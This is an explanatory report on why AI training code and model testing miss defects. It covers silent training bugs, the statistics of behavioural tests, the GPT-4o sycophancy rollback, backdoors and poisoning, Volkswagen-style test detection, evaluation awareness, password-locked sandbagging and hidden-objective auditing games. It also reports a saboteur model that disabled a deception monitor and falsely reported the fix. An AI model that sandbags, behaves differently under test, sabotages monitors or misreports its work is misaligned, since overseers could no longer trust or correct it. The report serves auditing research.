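A bug in the 2022 training of the language model BLOOM-176B shows the kind of fault TrainCheck detects. The developers spread the model across 384 processors and kept several copies of certain small layers, which should have stayed identical. The bug limited the size of updates to only one copy, so the copies drifted apart. The loss and accuracy looked normal, and the team took 10 days to notice. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug, TrainCheck reported it one training step after the bug first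 took effect, using a rule inferred from other programs that such copies should match.

In a test on 20 reproduced real silent errors, TrainCheck detected 18, each within one training step of the error taking effect. Its reports identified the exact cause in 10 cases and came close in the other eight. Methods that monitor the loss, accuracy and similar overall measures found only two of the 20. TrainCheck missed a miscounted number of training steps and a fault in the code that saves checkpoints, because it does not track simple variables or analyse variables inside individual functions.

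On programs with no known bugs, TrainCheck's false-alarm rate was below 2% when it had learned its rules from five or six similar programs, and below 5% with two or three. But in one investigation of a real bug, where it had learned its rules from a single, quite different program, only 52 of its 100 warnings were genuine.

Amazon's system compares each part of a training run with a trusted reference, such as the model's official release, instead of learning rules from examples. Wen and colleagues recorded which kind of check first found each of the 61 problems.

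| Check | Problems found first | Silent problems among them |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing data handling, loading, saving, weight updates and export with a reference | 26 | 23 |
| Comparing the calculations in one training step with a reference | 10 | 6 |
| Reading the code | 4 | 2 |
| Watching whole training runs | 21 | 1 |

Watching the runs caught crashes and stalls but almost none of the silent problems. At least 16 of the 32 silent problems were in runs that passed these checks. Reading the code was also rarely the first check to find a problem. It found four first, but the AI agent noticed these while preparing the other checks and did not do a full review. Reading the code was much more useful for explaining a problem that another check had found, and 50 of the 61 diagnoses traced the problem to the code.

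Other tools check less but are easier to use. *torchtest2* (2026) needs only a model and one batch of data, so a developer can run it before the rest of the pipeline exists. *TTrace* (2025) compares intermediate values from a training run on many processors with those from a reference program, because a faulty run can have nearly the same loss curve as a correct one.

Some training faults come from hardware, so an inspector could read every line of the training program and find nothing wrong. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) describes defective processors that silently miscalculate on particular training data. ByteDance finds them by replaying the exact work that went wrong, and has dealt with 40 incidents this way.

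### AI models as code reviewers

AI models can also review the pipeline's code, which is useful because a large developer may have far more of it than people can review closely. At Anthropic, people review most of the code used directly in model development, and a Claude model checks proposed changes for common errors and for mismatches between their intended and actual effects. Research code goes through the automatic check less consistently. Anthropic describes the reward-code error without saying whether either kind of review had covered the faulty code.

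Samsonau's tool, scicode-lint, uses a small AI model to check each file against 66 prepared questions, such as whether the code calculates an average from data that includes the test set. In 50 short programs that another AI model had written with deliberate bugs, the tool found 85% of the bugs, and 58% of its warnings were correct.

The tool's results on real code varied widely with the type of fault. On data-science notebooks labelled by people, it found every case of preprocessing leakage, and 65% of those warnings were correct. It found only 18% of the cases where a program used the same test data repeatedly, and failed to detect records that appeared in both the training and the test data. On new code from published scientific papers, another AI model judged 54% of its warnings correct overall, but only 11% of those about the training of AI models. The tool runs on a model with just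 8 billion parameters, so a larger model may do better. Older tools that follow data through a program by fixed rules have reached 93% precision on leakage, but they cover far fewer types of fault.

Dong tested a larger commercial model on short Python functions that had passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. The model flagged 10.7% of the defective functions in a single reading. Over eight readings, it flagged 30.0% of them at least once, along with 16.0% of the correct functions. Many of the defects it missed seem to have involved behaviour that the specification didn't define, so a reviewer had little to check the code against.

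False alarms waste a lot of effort when defects are rare. In a pipeline with 1,000 functions, 20 of them defective, eight readings at the same rates would flag six of the defective functions and about 157 of the correct ones. An engineer would have to examine about 27 warnings for each real defect found. Training pipelines differ from Dong's short functions, so the true ratio could be better or worse.

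The reviewer's instructions also make a large difference. When Dong asked the model to review one step of a scientific program, but opened the task with a description of the whole problem, it flagged 87.7% of the defective steps and 68.7% of the correct ones. It sometimes complained that a single step did not solve the whole problem. After Dong rewrote the task to focus on the step, the model flagged 72.8% of the defective steps and 36.0% of the correct ones in the same code. To find out how well an AI reviewer works on their own pipeline, developers therefore have to plant known faults in it and count how many the reviewer finds.

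## Which defects does behavioural testing find that source code does not show?

A model can learn something from its training data that its developers did not want, even when the training code does exactly what they intended. An inspector can sometimes guess that this will happen, but someone has to query the model to find out whether it did, and how badly.

### How correct code produces a defective model

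The simplest cause is skewed data. Suppose 95% of the old support chats behind the furniture shop's chatbot were in English and 5% in Polish, and that the chatbot gets 2% of its English answers wrong and 22% of its Polish ones. If today's customers use the two languages in the same proportions, the overall error rate is:

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 22% = 3%

A manager who sees only the overall error rate of 3% has no reason to suspect that Polish speakers get a wrong answer more than one time in five. An inspector can count the Polish chats and expect problems, but can't work out the error rate from that count. If the original language model was already good at Polish, a 5% share of Polish chats might have been enough.

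A model can also learn a rule that fits the training data but differs from the one its developers intended. Suppose customers in the old chats nearly always gave the right delivery date, so staff nearly always accepted it. The model might learn to check the date against the order or to agree with the customer. Both habits produce almost the same replies in training, so correct training code rewards them almost equally. The difference matters only when a customer gets the date wrong.

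Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, describe a general limit on inspection. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on the architecture, settings and learning algorithm. Even the same training procedure can produce different models, partly because the weights may start from different values. These models can differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, so an auditor often cannot work out a system's behaviour from its training data alone.

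Reading the source code can still show which design choices to question. Around 2017, Facebook's News Feed by design gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like" when it ranked posts. Cen and Alur recount that the company's data scientists later found that posts attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019. An earlier audit of the ranking procedure might have made the company justify the weight, but someone had to examine the posts to learn its effect.

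Faults can also arise between a model and its tools when each works as designed. Suppose the shop's order system records a delivery on 3 April as 03/04, and the model, trained mostly on American text, reads this as 4 March. If the customer asks for a refund on 10 April, a week after delivery, the model says that 37 days have passed and the 30-day refund period is over. An inspector might notice that the format is ambiguous, but only a test shows how the model reads it. The test also has to use an ambiguous date, since 20/04 can only mean 20 April.

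### Designing a behavioural test

A behavioural test starts with a claim precise enough to be proved false, such as "the chatbot gives the wrong refund period in at most 1% of refund questions". Cen and Alur write such a requirement as a function g, and a system f complies if g(f) is zero or less. In this example, g(f) is the chatbot's failure rate minus 0.01.

Next, the tester decides which inputs count and in what proportions. For this claim, a random sample of last month's refund questions would be reasonable. If Polish speakers are a particular concern, the tester can stratify this sample too, adding extra Polish questions.

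The tester also needs a scoring rule, ideally fixed before anyone sees the replies. The rule should cover whether an answer such as "about a month" counts as correct. A program that searches for "30 days" would wrongly accept "it is no longer 30 days", and human scorers also make mistakes.

The uncertainty of the result also depends on the sample size. If 6 of 300 replies are wrong, the best estimate of the failure rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. That range includes the 1% limit, so the test is not enough to tell whether the chatbot meets it.

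The outcome of an unsettled case depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare this to a legal presumption. An auditor can presume that a system complies until the evidence shows otherwise, or that it does not. Suppose the shop hands over only 20 questions, and the chatbot's true failure rate is 3%. If the auditor presumes compliance and uses the usual 5% significance level, they need two wrong answers to reject the claim, so the chatbot will pass about 88% of the time. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, even 20 correct answers are far too few to show compliance, so the shop has a reason to supply more data.

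New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The city's rules call for enough data to make the audit "statistically significant" but do not specify whether the auditor should presume compliance or non-compliance. Cen and Alur point out that presuming compliance gives employers an incentive to release as little data as possible. A significance test can also only reject a presumption, not confirm it, so an audit that presumes a tool is fair will never produce a significant result in the tool's favour, even if the tool is fair.

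Testing many properties also makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor checks 20 independent properties of a compliant system, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%.

### The rule of three

Testers often find no failures at all, which does not mean that the failure rate is zero. As with the sampled training episodes, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability that the system fails on each input. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

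(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The bound is about 1% after 300 tests and about 0.1% after 3,000. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, a tester needs about three million tests without a failure. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

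A program can send three million queries, but a person who takes a minute to judge each reply would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, to score them. Yet failures this rare matter for a popular system. OpenAI's spring 2025 statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. If each made just one request a week, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about 500 times a week.

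A test that allows no failures also often fails good systems. A chatbot that is wrong 0.5% of the time easily meets the 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of answering 300 questions without a mistake. If the test instead has about 1,950 questions and allows up to 12 wrong answers, the same chatbot passes about four times in five, while one that is wrong 1% of the time still passes only about one time in 20.

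The rule also gives much looser bounds for subgroups. If 15 of the 300 questions are in Polish and the chatbot answers all of them correctly, the upper bound on its Polish failure rate is still about 18%.

### Do the test inputs resemble real use?

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and that the inputs come from the same distribution as real use, but both assumptions often fail.

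Suppose a tester writes 30 refund questions and has a language model reword each one ten times. If the chatbot treats all the rewordings of a question alike, the 300 results carry about as much information as 30, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%.

A mismatch between the test and real use can cause a larger error. Suppose the chatbot answers 3,000 typed questions correctly, but 2% of real customers send a photograph of their receipt, and the test included no photographs. The 0.1% upper bound on the failure rate applies only to typed questions. The chatbot could fail on every photograph, for an overall failure rate of about 2%, and testing three million more typed questions would not reveal it.

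Scoring errors also loosen the upper bound on the failure rate. If scorers miss 30% of failures, as Basili and Selby's testers did, a run of n tests with no recorded failures supports a bound of about 4.3/n.

Testers can also search for failures deliberately, using each reply to choose the next input. Cen and Alur note that this makes an audit more likely to detect non-compliance. But the proportion of failures in such a search does not estimate the failure rate in normal use, because the tester chose inputs that were likely to cause failures.

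A test result applies only to the version tested. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and strictly speaking each would need its own three million tests.

### What black-box evidence establishes

Despite these limits, Cen and Alur argue that auditors need black-box access at a minimum, because the same data, code or architecture could produce many different models. Behavioural testing can show directly that a system gives a wrong answer. Finding outdated chats in the training data reveals only a possible cause of wrong answers, because the model may not have learned from them.

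Behavioural testing also has practical advantages. The developer does not have to reveal trade secrets, and the auditor can try situations that have not yet occurred. The same test also works on differently built systems, provided they take the same kind of input and give the same kind of output.

Black-box audit results show how a system would behave in practice only if the auditor queried the same system that users reach and that system does not behave differently when tested. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they write that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice. They concede part of this by listing, as future work, how to ensure that audit evidence reflects the deployed system.

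They also concede that black-box audits have several limits. An audit of this kind cannot establish what the developers intended, which matters because blame depends on intent in much of US law, or whether the developers followed good practice. It does not necessarily show what the developers should change to fix a problem, and a person harmed by a decision may not learn the reason for it. Auditors need other evidence for all of these, and source code is one possible source.

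### X's published code and its running feed

X, formerly Twitter, has released parts of the code behind its "For You" feed several times, and outside researchers have also tested the feed itself. For each post, machine-learning models estimate the probability that a particular user will like it, reply to it, report it and so on. A formula then combines the estimates, and posts with higher scores rank higher:

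score = sum of (weight × probability) over all the actions

Twitter first released its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan explains that Twitter withheld the trained models and the user data because releasing them would have violated users' privacy. Outsiders therefore could not run the models to find out why Twitter had recommended a particular post. The code also lacked the weights, which Twitter kept elsewhere because it adjusted them often, so it had to publish them separately.

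The code showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of posts from paying subscribers by two to four. Narayanan warns against reading this as two to four times as many views. The effect on reach depends on the user, the post and how people respond to what they see, so only Twitter could have measured it.

In January 2026, X released the code for a new system that relies on a neural network similar to its Grok language model. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that X left out the weights this time, "for security reasons", along with all information about the training data. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the new design moved more decisions into neural networks, where even X's engineers may not understand them. In May, X (2026) added a small trained model so that outsiders could run the whole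 process, but its documentation still gave the formula without the values of the weights.

According to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), the release of 13 August 2026 contained much more, including the code that X uses to train and run its ranking model, Phoenix, and the weights in the formula. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and reporting the post −234. X explained the next day that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not actual likes and reports, after some readers had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X also said that the probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like.

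Suppose Phoenix gives a post a 2% chance of a like and a 0.001% chance of a report. The like adds 0.01 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.002. Now suppose Phoenix has learned to overestimate reports for posts in a certain dialect, and predicts a 0.004% chance instead. The report then subtracts about 0.009, which cancels nearly all the benefit of the like. The formula and its weights are the same in both cases, so someone would need the trained model or the running feed to find this serious subgroup error.

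X did not publish everything needed to check for such an error. It supplied synthetic data and scaled-down configurations for experiments. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the release, lists the live Phoenix weights among the omissions. *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, by Kumari, reports that X also withheld the Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, so that spammers could not learn to avoid them. Some published settings, such as those that promote new authors, vary by experimental group, so the code alone does not determine what a given user sees.

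ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) says that outside researchers had independently trained and run the Phoenix scoring system before the release. That is good evidence that the code works, but it does not establish that X runs the same code or that a model trained elsewhere ranks posts as X's does. In July, Elon Musk had promised a more relevant check, in which third parties would verify that the running system matches the public code (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026).

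*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run without X's help in the summer of 2023, a few months after the first code release. The researchers paid active US users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, assigned at random, and 4,965 people completed the study. Some also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they saw under each setting.

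In the recorded posts, the algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party allegiance did not change significantly. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to users still following accounts that the algorithm had led them to follow.

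The engagement formula has no term for politics, so no one could have predicted these results from it. But the estimated effect of switching the algorithm on comes only from about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed, which most users had not done. X has since replaced the ranking system. The experiment also cannot show whether the tilt came from a deliberate setting or from what the models learned about users' behaviour. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier work that found a right-wing tilt in Twitter's algorithm well before Musk bought the company, so his ownership cannot be the whole explanation.

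### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Behavioural testing can also miss a defect that is obvious in the outputs. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI did not blame a coding error. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An inspector could have seen the new signal and asked whether people tend to reward agreement, but the strength of the combined effect would have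 been much harder to predict from the code.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran its standard sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing it with the old version, and people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company released the update on the basis of the test questions and the A/B test.

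A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. The test relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings used in training, so a model that had learned to please its users would tend to score well. More users would have made the score more precise without removing that bias. The expert testers judged the model by different criteria, even if they could not say exactly what those were.

The testers' doubts look correct in hindsight, but OpenAI does not report how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out fine. If they have doubts about most releases, a vague objection is little help in deciding which ones to stop.

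By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch checks and would block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even on the basis of testers' impressions and even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. OpenAI made these commitments a week after the failure, so they are not evidence of how well later launches went. The new tests also target a defect OpenAI already knows about, and it acknowledged that its evaluations would not catch everything.

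## Why can a system pass its tests and still be defective?

GPT-4o's flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, so OpenAI's testers at least had a chance to notice it. Other defects stay hidden during testing. The furniture shop's chatbot can illustrate three ways this happens:

- The chatbot approves any refund if the message contains a certain ten-letter code, and no tester happens to type it.
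- The chatbot behaves well in conversations that look like tests and badly in others.
- The supplier removes the worst conversations from the logs before an auditor sees them.

### Triggers that no test hits

There are 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possible ten-letter codes. A tester who sent a million messages a second would need about four and a half years to try them all. By the rule of three, a long run of random tests with no failures would show that ordinary customers rarely trigger the fault by accident, but someone who knows the code can trigger it every time.

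Researchers call a hidden trigger like this a backdoor. An inspector could find the line that checks for the trigger if a programmer wrote it into the serving software. But if an attacker added it through the training data, the source code would look normal, and the evidence would be old chats in that data where the same odd string comes before a refund. An auditor without the original data would have only the weights to examine.

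Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application with a tiny change, such as to the last digits of the loan amount.

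"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves in its first theorem that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor, activated with a secret key, to any classifier. If secure digital signatures exist, no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the original and altered versions differ, even if it can query both. A bank using the classifier would therefore find the two versions equally accurate on any test it could run. The theorem does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who looks inside the model.

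The second theorem shows that a backdoor can stay hidden even from an auditor who has the weights and all the training data, but it applies only to certain simple training methods that start from randomly drawn features. The dishonest trainer runs the standard algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, such as some involving lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), have no fast solution.

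An inspector would find nothing wrong with the standard algorithm or the data in that case. Even a record of the random numbers would not help, because no efficient test can tell rigged numbers from fairly drawn ones. The auditor would have to supply the numbers or obtain proof that the trainer drew them fairly. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest both, but note that these remedies work only when the trainer provides just the computing power to run an agreed procedure. Both are much harder when the client also relies on the trainer's expertise.

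Goldwasser and colleagues' conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions is too broad for an auditor with the weights, because their second theorem covers small, specialised models and does not extend to large language models. Both theorems also require a deliberate attacker, so they do not imply that accidental faults are equally hard to detect. A client may also be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it, by adding random noise to each input. This can work if the client knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are, although an attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it. A little further training is less reliable, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it.

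An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who install a trigger rule only through the labels on training examples. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can recover it by running the same training. A rule too hard for anyone to learn therefore cannot be installed this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker and was unrecoverable. But the defender needs examples already marked as triggering the backdoor or not, and an auditor with no reason for suspicion will not have any.

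Several projects in 2026 looked for traces of poisoning in the weights instead. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that poisoned models scored about the same on standard tests as models given the same extra training without the poisoned data, but that the poisoned models' weights had moved further from the original model's. An auditor needs the training recipe to know how much movement is normal, and the weights alone do not provide it. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) requires the original model and about five clean models trained from it. It does not require poisoned examples or running the suspect model.

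AI models can also read weights directly. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), OpenAI's Astra examined the weights of small language models without running any code. It picked out a model poisoned throughout its training in all 10 attempts, and one poisoned by a little extra training afterwards in 7 of 10. It could often tell which model was suspicious but not what the model would do. Such a result gives an auditor reason to investigate further, and perhaps to refuse approval, but does not identify the trigger.

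### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

The clearest precedent for a system that behaves differently under test comes from ordinary software in cars. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory by running a car in place on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. One American test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. Because the pattern is public, any laboratory can repeat the test, but manufacturers can also program their cars to recognise it.

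Volkswagen's diesel cars passed US emissions tests, but in 2014 researchers at West Virginia University tested cars on the road and found that two Volkswagen models emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the limit allowed. On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency formally accused the company of circumventing its tests. Some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount in normal driving.

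In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) analysed the firmware, the software built into the engine's control unit, to work out how it detected emissions tests. When the engine started, the software checked that temperatures and air pressure were within a range that included test conditions. It then compared the distance travelled over time with the profiles of known tests. Later versions held ten profiles, and for three of them the software also checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel by more than 20 degrees. Once the journey no longer fitted any profile, the software switched to settings with weaker emission controls.

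This check did not have to be precise. If the software misclassified a real journey as a test, the car only ran more cleanly for a while, so the designers could have it treat every journey as a test until something ruled that out. General Motors had used a cruder check in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off, so the software treated having it on as a sign of real driving.

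Someone reading Volkswagen's firmware without prior suspicion could have overlooked the check. Its documentation called it an "acoustic condition", which sounds like noise control. The code and the settings also came from different companies. Bosch made the control unit and, as far as Contag and colleagues could tell, wrote all its code, while the carmakers chose the values that determined what it did. Bosch's code alone would have shown that the software could compare a journey with stored curves, but an inspector also needed Volkswagen's values to see that the curves matched official tests.

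The road tests came first and showed that emissions were too high, but they could not establish whether the cause was a deliberate scheme or, say, a badly designed catalyst. The firmware analysis then identified the cause. It also let Contag and colleagues write a program to search other firmware for the same pattern. They ran it on 926 images and found potential defeat devices, as regulators call such mechanisms, in 406. Testing that many versions on the road would have taken far more work.

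Their program looked specifically for Volkswagen's design. Fiat's 500X used a timer instead. The researchers found the timer through a separate analysis, after road data had shown high emissions and prompted an investigation in Europe.

### Do AI models recognise tests?

A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone writing a check like Volkswagen's. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The training code may contain no sign of it, and finding many descriptions of safety tests in the training data would suggest it but not prove it.

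Sometimes a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, does this significantly more than its predecessors. Researchers with access to a model's activations can also look for awareness that the model does not put into words. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the results by turn in the main behavioural tests:

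| Evidence of test awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

Excluding unclear cases, roughly six in seven of the turns with signs of awareness had them only in the activations, so someone reading only the text would have missed them. The activations indicated awareness in about 29% of conversations. Anthropic considered this rate low enough, together with its other evidence, to have a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour in unusual situations.

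A model's awareness that it is being tested makes its good behaviour weaker evidence, though it doesn't prove that the model would behave worse outside the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI later added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and named evaluation awareness among the limitations. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tested Astra, went further, saying that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests "do not provide substantial evidence" either way, according to Transformer, a publication that covers AI.

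Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025) says that the model often recognised three extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail, as tests. Anthropic did not trust the model's behaviour in them to represent what it would do in a real emergency, and decided that the results were not worth reporting in full.

A particular worry is sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do. If it fails a test of dangerous abilities on purpose, its developer may release it with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well auditors could detect this. One team trained five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading outputs, trying different prompts and examining activations. It found one, missed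 the other and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging.

The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. A single correct worked example was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Restoring the ability may be enough for a developer who only wants to know what a model can do, but not for an auditor who has to decide whether the model was hiding it.

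Auditors did much better when the models had no training in concealment. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign ones. A researcher helped by an automated testing agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summary identified only one saboteur. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but this got lost among about 2,100 test conversations, many of which contained other odd behaviour. The tests had triggered the defect, and the failure came in summarising the results.

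### A hidden objective in training data and weights

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) asked four teams to investigate a model that had learned to seek high ratings from reward models, the AI systems that rate replies during training, even where those ratings were flawed. The model had also learned to hide this objective.

Marks and colleagues trained the model in three stages. First, it learned from invented documents that described 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws, and finally to resist questions designed to make it confess. A tester might notice chocolate in an unlikely recipe, or a month with "31.0 days", without seeing the connection between them that the training documents described.

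Three of the four teams discovered the objective. A person who knows the answer can't play again, so Anthropic later gave the same game to AI agents, which can start fresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that a single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Success depended on a tool for searching the training data by meaning and on tools for interpreting the model's internals. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

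The game probably favours data search, because the model's training documents described its flaws in plain language. An auditor who searched for the right subject could read about them. If a model learned a similar objective from millions of scored replies, its data might contain no such document.

The weights would still contain whatever the model had learned, but they are harder to read. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a similar model from Meta's Llama 3.3. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activations into many patterns, and found one pattern that appeared both when the model exploited a flaw and when it processed the invented documents. The pattern linked habits that looked unrelated. But the researchers already knew the secret, and they were unsure whether the pattern would have led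 an auditor to it.

Black-box results depended heavily on the training that taught models not to confess their flaws. One technique gives the model a text about "the assistant" to complete, so that it no longer answers as the assistant. With this technique, 11.4% of samples from the original model revealed information about the flaws, compared with almost none from the replica.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent had no access to the training data, so the benchmark mainly compares questioning a model with looking inside it.

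With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool was a black-box method that raised this to 58.0% by having a second AI model write many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that used the activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it for models with the stronger training against confession. One of these tools made models admit to faults they did not have, so the agent pursued false leads.

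Models that had learned the behaviour from documents were also easier to audit than those that had learned it from example conversations. In the hardest group, where models learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession, average success was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

Weights may be more useful than these results suggest, because the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by 2026 standards, and often failed to follow up good clues. With one model, the activations pointed clearly to competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never discovered that the model was faking solutions to pass fixed tests. Two months later, *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reported better results on the same benchmark than any earlier black-box or white-box tool. An introspection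 adapter is a small set of extra weights trained to make a model describe behaviour it has learned, so an auditor needs access to the model's weights to add one.

### When the audited party controls the evidence

Training data, code and weights help an auditor only if they are genuine. A supplier who had poisoned the shop's chatbot could hand over the old chats with the poisoned ones removed. The code would look normal and a search of the data would find nothing. The weights might still contain traces of the poisoning, if the supplier handed over the right ones. The auditor could send the same questions to the supplied copy and the live chatbot, and treat different answers as a warning. Matching answers would be weaker evidence that the copy is genuine, because the two might differ only on inputs the auditor never tried.

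The laboratory correctly measured the exhaust of a Volkswagen that was running more cleanly than usual, so the company did not have to falsify any readings. Regulators could have checked every instrument and record in the laboratory and still approved the car.

Much of Contag and colleagues' evidence came from people outside the companies. They got Bosch's technical documents from websites for car-tuning enthusiasts and could not be certain that these were authentic, so they checked that key functions in the documents matched the code in the firmware. They downloaded most of the Volkswagen group's firmware from the company's official portal for repair shops. The Fiat firmware came from a tuning site that sold it as unmodified, but the main findings agreed with tests by Germany's motor vehicle authority. An auditor of an AI system can compare sources in the same way, for example by checking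 whether dates and file counts in the training logs match the data the developer supplied.

AI systems can also tamper with evidence themselves, now that developers use them to maintain monitoring software and review other models. In one simulated task that Treutlein and colleagues describe, a saboteur model had to repair a program that scanned AI outputs for signs of deception and resistance to shutdown but kept running out of memory. The model emptied the lists of phrases the program searched for, then reported that the service was fixed. Anyone who read the two edits would have seen that the program could no longer detect anything, but a test that checked only for crashes would have passed.

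## How do configuration and serving faults escape both methods?

An inspector and a tester can both miss a defect even when nobody has hidden it. In the furniture shop example, the outdated search setting existed only on the live site, so the supplier could not have found it in its own code or on its test server.

Inspectors usually read the code repository, but many settings are stored elsewhere, such as in a control panel, a routing table or a prompt that staff can edit on the live system. Testers have a similar problem, because the software version, server and session they test may all differ from a customer's. Staff often use an internal version with unreleased features, and test questions usually open a fresh conversation, whereas a customer may return to an earlier one.

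Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two sets of such faults, one in September 2025 and one in April 2026. It traced both sets to the software and settings around its Claude models.

### Three serving bugs in August 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, and the company wants the answers to be equally good on all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse for some users.

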